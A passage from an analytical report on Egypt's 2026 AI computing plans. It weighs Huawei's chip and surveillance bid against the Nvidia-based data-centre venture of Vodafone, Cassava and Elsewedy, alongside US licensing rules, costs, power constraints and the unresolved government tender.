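A split would have had drawbacks, however. Nvidia and Huawei chips use different software, so the government would need engineers for both, and two small systems would be less useful for large training jobs than one. Washington might also refuse to license Nvidia chips for a site connected to Huawei equipment. Separate buildings and networks would reduce that risk but add expense. For an order this size, it would probably have been simpler to choose one supplier for the tender and leave other projects, such as Heka Data's, to its competitors.

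### The warnings about dependence

A customer that buys from both countries can still become dependent within each system. Adeli warns that the company that provides the chips may also provide the cloud software, security, maintenance and next generation of hardware. Each addition makes it harder for the customer to leave. theCUBE Research describes a deliberate version of this, in which a supplier offers a price that competitors cannot match, becomes embedded in the customer's networks and records, and then controls what the customer pays. Nobody has published Huawei's price, so there is no proof that it took the first of these steps in Egypt.

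American restrictions could make a Huawei system even harder to leave. General Prohibition 10 covers servicing chips as well as buying them, so a Western contractor might refuse to help Egypt move its data off Ascend servers. theCUBE Research argues that the US guidance on Ascend chips makes the obstacle to switching legal rather than commercial. The risk is limited because Egyptian engineers could copy the data themselves if they had full access to the system.

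An American system would depend on a licence that Washington could withdraw. Chips already installed would normally keep running, but Egypt might be unable to replace or add to them. In either case, Egypt would benefit from having trained staff who did not work for the supplier. Azzam, the technology specialist, advised Egypt to train local engineers and involve Egyptian companies in operation and maintenance. He also suggested giving universities and start-ups access to the computers to develop their own models.

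theCUBE Research recommends buying the hardware and hosting separately from the parts that are hardest to replace, such as the AI models, encryption keys and identity systems. Egypt had already made a start. In February 2026 it launched Karnak, a national language model. The numbers that Karnak learned in training, and the Arabic texts used to train it, can be copied to another supplier's machines. Engineers would have to adapt the software, but they would not have to train the model again.

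The surveillance system would be much less portable. iFlytek would own the recognition software, and different programs usually describe the same face with different strings of numbers, so Egypt might have to convert millions of stored face records if it changed supplier. It could do this only if it kept the original photographs and had the right to export its records. Egypt would therefore need to settle those rights before signing, while Huawei still wanted its first confirmed foreign sale.

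## The data-centre deals that followed, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026, six days after Xi Jinping left Cairo, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric agreed to build a data centre in Egypt for up to $1 billion. Part of it would run on Nvidia technology. Vodafone Business sells telecoms and cloud services to organisations, Cassava builds digital infrastructure in Africa, and Elsewedy is an Egyptian company that makes cables and builds power systems. Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindy, attended the signing.

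Some accounts give a later date. Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, says Hindy announced the project on 9 September. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches $1bn data centre project, first sovereign AI facility* dates the signing to the same day. But w.media's *Egyptian data center venture targets US$ 1 billion investment* (2026) had already relayed the press release on 8 September.

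### Two agreements, one of them for AI

The three companies agreed to set up a venture called Africa Data Centres Egypt. It would start with 20 megawatts of capacity over its first three years and aim for 200. It would mainly store and process data and provide cloud services, according to ITWeb Africa's *Egypt unveils major data-centre investment*.

Vodafone Business and Cassava signed a second agreement the same day, without Elsewedy, to launch what they call Egypt's first "AI factory", a data centre equipped to train and run AI models. Customers would rent time on Nvidia's chips instead of buying them (GPU-as-a-service). Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* describes the AI factory as part of the larger project, while ITWeb Africa treats it as a separate facility.

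The published figures of 200 megawatts and $1 billion are for the three-company venture, but press accounts often merge the two agreements into a single AI data centre of that size and value, built on Nvidia technology. Neither Nvidia nor its partners appear to have said how many chips the AI factory would have, which model they would be, or what they would cost.

The budget is also too small for a site full of Nvidia's best chips. At about 500 chips per megawatt, 20 megawatts could power about 10,000 B300s. At the estimated price of $40,000 each, these would cost about $400 million, twice the $200 million planned for the whole first phase. Chips for 200 megawatts would cost about $4 billion. The $1 billion therefore probably pays mostly for buildings, power and cooling. Much of the space may hold ordinary servers, or customers may bring their own equipment.

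An earlier plan suggests roughly how large the AI part could be. In 2025 Cassava intended to deploy 12,000 GPUs across South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Techpoint Africa. If each country got an equal share, Egypt would have 2,400, slightly more than the 2,008 chips in Huawei's offer, and current Nvidia chips are several times faster than Huawei's. The 2,400 GPUs would need about five megawatts, a quarter of the first phase's capacity. Cassava has not said that it will divide the chips equally, so Egypt could get far fewer.

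### Who builds, runs and pays for it

Elsewedy is responsible for construction and the power supply, including substations, cables and transmission links. Cassava will operate the data centres and manage the relationship with Nvidia. Vodafone will provide cloud services and bring in business customers, Williams reported.

The government is not one of the partners. Egypt's communications ministry expects the venture to attract $200 million of foreign direct investment at first and $1 billion by completion, and to create up to 200 direct and 2,000 indirect jobs. The initial investment forecast is hard to reconcile with AFP's figure of $200 million for the entire cost of the first phase, because Elsewedy is Egyptian and any money it puts in would not be foreign investment.

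Vodacom, the South African group that includes Vodafone Egypt, gave more detail on the ownership in November. *Vodacom eyes SA and Kenya for AI data centre hubs after Egypt* (McLeod, 2026) reports that Vodafone Egypt will own about 30% of the venture. If it pays in proportion, it would contribute about $60 million to the first phase and $300 million to the full project. TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026) confirms that Vodafone Egypt will invest alongside Cassava and Elsewedy. It is less clear how those two will divide the rest, or how much the partners will borrow.

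The AI factory is also part of Vodafone Egypt's plan to invest more than 20 billion Egyptian pounds across the country in the current financial year, according to Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory*. The statement does not give the AI factory's share of that sum.

### Chip licences

No US licence for the project's chips appears to have been announced. In its statement, Cassava Technologies calls itself Nvidia's first cloud partner in Africa, but this commercial status does not replace the licence that shipments to Egypt require.

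The silence does not mean that Washington has refused. The first phase lasts three years, and the partners may not apply for US approval until they know which chips they want and when the building will be ready. The AI factory still depends on Washington's decision, which its owners do not control.

Renting out the chips could also make the conditions stricter. A ministry that buys a system for itself has only one user to vouch for, but Cassava would have many, and some could be Chinese companies operating in Egypt. If those companies together rented the equivalent of more than about 222 B300s, the US rule of November 2026 could require another licence, so Cassava would probably have to check who owns its customers.

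### Reasons to expect delays

Cassava was late with a similar project in South Africa, where it promised to have Nvidia computing running by June 2025 but began deploying it only in March 2026, according to Williams, who cites bne IntelliNews. South Africa was the first of Cassava's five countries, so some of the problems may not recur. But Cassava already had data centres there, whereas the partners still have to build one in Egypt.

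Williams regards electricity as the main risk because Egypt has been short of power for years. A 20-megawatt site would draw much more power than Huawei's proposed system, and 200 megawatts would require substantial new grid connections. Having Elsewedy as a partner helps because the company regularly builds substations, but it cannot provide the fuel that Egypt's power stations lack.

As of 7 November, Williams had found no public reports of construction milestones or customer contracts, which is unsurprising two months after a signing. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* called the joint venture a "potential" $1 billion, a fair description of a project with signed partners but no announced customers.

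Larger data-centre plans had been announced in Egypt before. In February 2023 El Sewedy Data Centers, a subsidiary of El Sewedy Capital, and the Emirati company Gulf Data Hub signed a memorandum to build three complexes of four data centres each for $2.1 billion. Enterprise's *We could host Africa’s largest data center complex* (2023) gave a schedule of five to seven years. The September 2026 agreement is firmer than such a memorandum because the partners have agreed to form a company, and one of them has confirmed it will invest.

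### Did Washington win?

The claim that the US response led to the Nvidia-based project comes mainly from Alhurra, which the US government funds. Lee's article "Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington" lists the events in order: Huawei's bid, a rival American offer, Xi's visit, the minister's meeting with American developers and then the project. The order is right, but it does not show that one event caused the next. Lee does not identify any American official who negotiated the agreement, or report any promise of a licence or any US money.

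Alhurra's funding is a reason to check the claim, but not to dismiss it. AFP also mentioned the project alongside Huawei's bid and the American response, but did not say that either led to it.

The Egyptian project differs from the tender, and from the consortium that the State Department tried to form, in almost every respect:

| | The tender and Huawei's bid | The State Department's consortium | The Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy project |
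|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Egyptian government, as buyer | The same | Companies and public bodies, as tenants and renters |
| Purpose | Military, surveillance and other public services | A rival to Huawei's bid; no details published | Data storage, cloud services and rented AI computing |
| Companies | Huawei and iFlytek | Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, none of which confirmed a role | The three partners, with Nvidia as technology supplier |
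| Size | 2,008 chips, or roughly 2 to 3 megawatts | Not published | 20 megawatts, with a target of 200; number of chips not published |
| Origin | A government request for bids | The US reaction to Huawei's bid | Commercial plans, which for Cassava date from 2025 |

Only Nvidia appears in both of the last two columns. It would supply the project through Cassava, while AMD and Microsoft have no announced part in it. None of the three owners is American. Semafor's *Cassava Technologies to deploy Nvidia software in South Africa* (2025) describes Cassava as headquartered in the UK, and its founder, Strive Masiyiwa, is Zimbabwean. The venture, as announced, also lacks the American lead company that the US government's AI exports programme requires.

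### Plans made before August

In March 2025 Cassava announced that it would install Nvidia's technology in South Africa first and then at its other facilities, including in Egypt, as TechCentral's *Cassava Technologies to build ‘AI factory’ to serve Africa* (2025) reported. The announcement came about 17 months before Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid. Cassava already owned the operator Africa Data Centres, whose name the Egyptian venture uses.

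A year later, Cassava repeated the plan in a statement of 18 March 2026, carried in MEA Tech Watch's *Cassava scales African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* (2026). The statement announced the South African deployment and listed Egypt among the countries to follow. Neither version of the plan mentions Vodafone or Elsewedy, so the partners may have joined later. Even so, three large companies would have struggled to agree on a joint venture, its size and their roles in the 13 days between Bloomberg's report and the signing.

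Heka Data led the delegation of American developers whose meeting Lee places just before the agreement, but its project also began earlier. In June, it signed a memorandum with Egypt's electricity transmission company to study the power needs of a proposed data centre, according to Business Today Egypt's *EETC & Heca Data study electricity needs for planned data center* (2026), which spells the company's name "Heca". Both projects therefore look like part of Egypt's existing drive for private data centres.

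American diplomacy may still have helped in smaller ways. The embassy had promoted American AI infrastructure in Cairo in July. Officials could also have encouraged Nvidia, reassured the partners about licences or pressed the ministry to hold the ceremony soon after Xi's visit. The minister had his own reason for holding it then, because a project with Nvidia technology showed that Egypt had not chosen China's side. No participant appears to have publicly credited Washington.

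Nvidia stands to gain more from this agreement than the State Department does. It could get a route into a large market through an existing partner, although it has not announced a sale in Egypt. The department wanted to offer an alternative to Huawei for the Egyptian government's own data centres, which the agreement does not cover.

Lee also argues more broadly that Chinese technology companies have many agreements in the region but few deep ones. Alhurra's parent organisation counted dozens of agreements by large Chinese technology companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022 involving SenseTime, a facial recognition company. Much of the work was in surveillance and smart cities. Egypt partly fits this pattern, since Huawei's bid was small and included surveillance, while the Nvidia-based project is large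 and commercial. But Lee notes that the terms of many Chinese deals are secret, so there may be larger contracts whose value is unpublished. The Egyptian project's $1 billion is also a target, so it is hard to compare with money that a company has already committed.

### Could the new project replace the tender?

The AI factory might meet some of the needs behind the government's tender. Cassava Technologies includes government bodies among the intended customers, and a ministry could rent Nvidia chips to train an Arabic model or analyse crop images. Renting would avoid the large upfront payment for a system, and the ministry could stop if a better offer came along.

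Renting is much less suitable for the military and surveillance work. An army is unlikely to want its records in a building that also serves banks and foreign companies. Analysing thousands of camera feeds needs computing power around the clock, and owning the chips is often cheaper for such constant use. American licence conditions might also restrict military and surveillance uses. Egypt could sensibly rent from Cassava for civilian work and buy from Huawei for the rest.

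The project gives Egypt more to lose by choosing Huawei. In August Egypt had few American data-centre plans that Washington could delay, but by mid-September it had a widely publicised project whose AI section needed American chips. US officials could withhold the licences for those chips if Cairo gave military work to Huawei, although there is no public sign that they have threatened to. Withholding them would hurt Nvidia and a British-based company as well as Egypt, and would undermine the American promise to be the more dependable supplier.

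### Plans from Sisi, Nvidia and new investors

On 19 September, President Sisi met the prime minister, Hindy and Major General Hany Mahmoud Mansour, who heads the armed forces' signals department. Sisi called for more investment in cloud computing and AI and for more hyperscale data centres. The Egyptian Presidency's account of the meeting does not give a number of sites, a budget or a supplier. Sisi set out priorities and left the ministry to find investors.

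Hindy reported on a training scheme that the ministry runs with the Egyptian Military Academy, and the meeting also covered cybersecurity. These items on the published agenda are a simpler explanation for the general's presence than a discussion of the tender, which includes military use. Sisi asked officials to ensure that the databases behind a new card for government services work together. Connected databases would make a population-wide search easier, but the presidency described the card only as a way to improve access to services.

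Five days later, the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on AI, computing, digital skills and start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*). It is unclear whether the two sides have since signed it. Like the memoranda that Egyptian agencies signed with Chinese companies in 2024, it would probably not oblige anyone to buy or supply anything.

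The memorandum could still matter more to the tender than the Vodafone project. Nvidia would deal directly with a ministry and could learn what computing power the government wants. It could also start training Egyptian engineers, as Huawei has long done.

In October Egypt's government expanded its plans to five to seven "mega data centres" over the next four to five years, and it expected some of them to sell services abroad by 2030 (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*). The 2030 target leaves little time for delay, because the first sites would have to open, find foreign customers and connect to them while builders were still working on the last.

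The plan would also need a lot of electricity. If each site reached 200 megawatts, the target for the Vodafone project, five would draw 1,000 megawatts and seven would draw 1,400. Africa Data Centres Association figures cited by Williams show that the whole of Africa had 360 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, 238 under construction and 656 planned. Seven sites would exceed the combined total of 1,254 megawatts. The government may be using "mega" to describe smaller sites, or it may expect few of them to reach full size.

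On 17 November the American technology company Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom Properties, a Saudi-backed developer, were reported to be partners in a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's New Administrative Capital. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) calls both companies American in its headline but describes Magnom as Saudi-backed in its text. This project can more reasonably be called an American investment than the Vodafone one, since an American company is a partner and not just a supplier. But it was still a plan to develop a site, and its chips would also need a US licence.

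Of these plans, only the Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy venture has both a signed agreement that the government witnessed and a named investor that later confirmed its stake. The Aedan and Magnom project has partners and a price. Sisi's instructions, the Nvidia memorandum and the plan for mega data centres were still intentions when they became public. None of them is a contract to supply AI chips to the Egyptian government.

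### What happened to Huawei's bid

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports that Egypt awarded the contract, rejected Huawei's bid or cancelled the tender, or that Huawei withdrew. Thompson was the last to state explicitly that Egypt had not decided, on 8 September. The latest account to mention competition between Chinese and American companies for data-centre contracts, by Williams on 8 November, does not mention an award.

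Egypt may still have decided privately. Governments often keep military and surveillance purchases secret, and Egypt would have had particular reason to do so while companies were seeking American chips for projects there. But if Egypt kept the order secret, Huawei would lose the publicity that made the order attractive.

A delay seems more likely. In September the communications ministry was still preparing its national data-centre strategy, which will set out how much storage and computing the state and the economy need. Amwal Al Ghad reports that the strategy will also include incentives for investors and plans to update the rules for advanced data centres. Officials could reasonably put off a purchase until they had finished estimating storage and computing needs, especially if they hoped for a written American offer in the meantime.

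Waiting has disadvantages for both sides. Ascend chips are scarce and more expensive than in August, so Huawei may no longer be willing to supply Egypt on the original terms. Egypt would also get its system later. Even if Cairo had accepted the bid in the first week of December, the promised 12 months would have run until December 2027.
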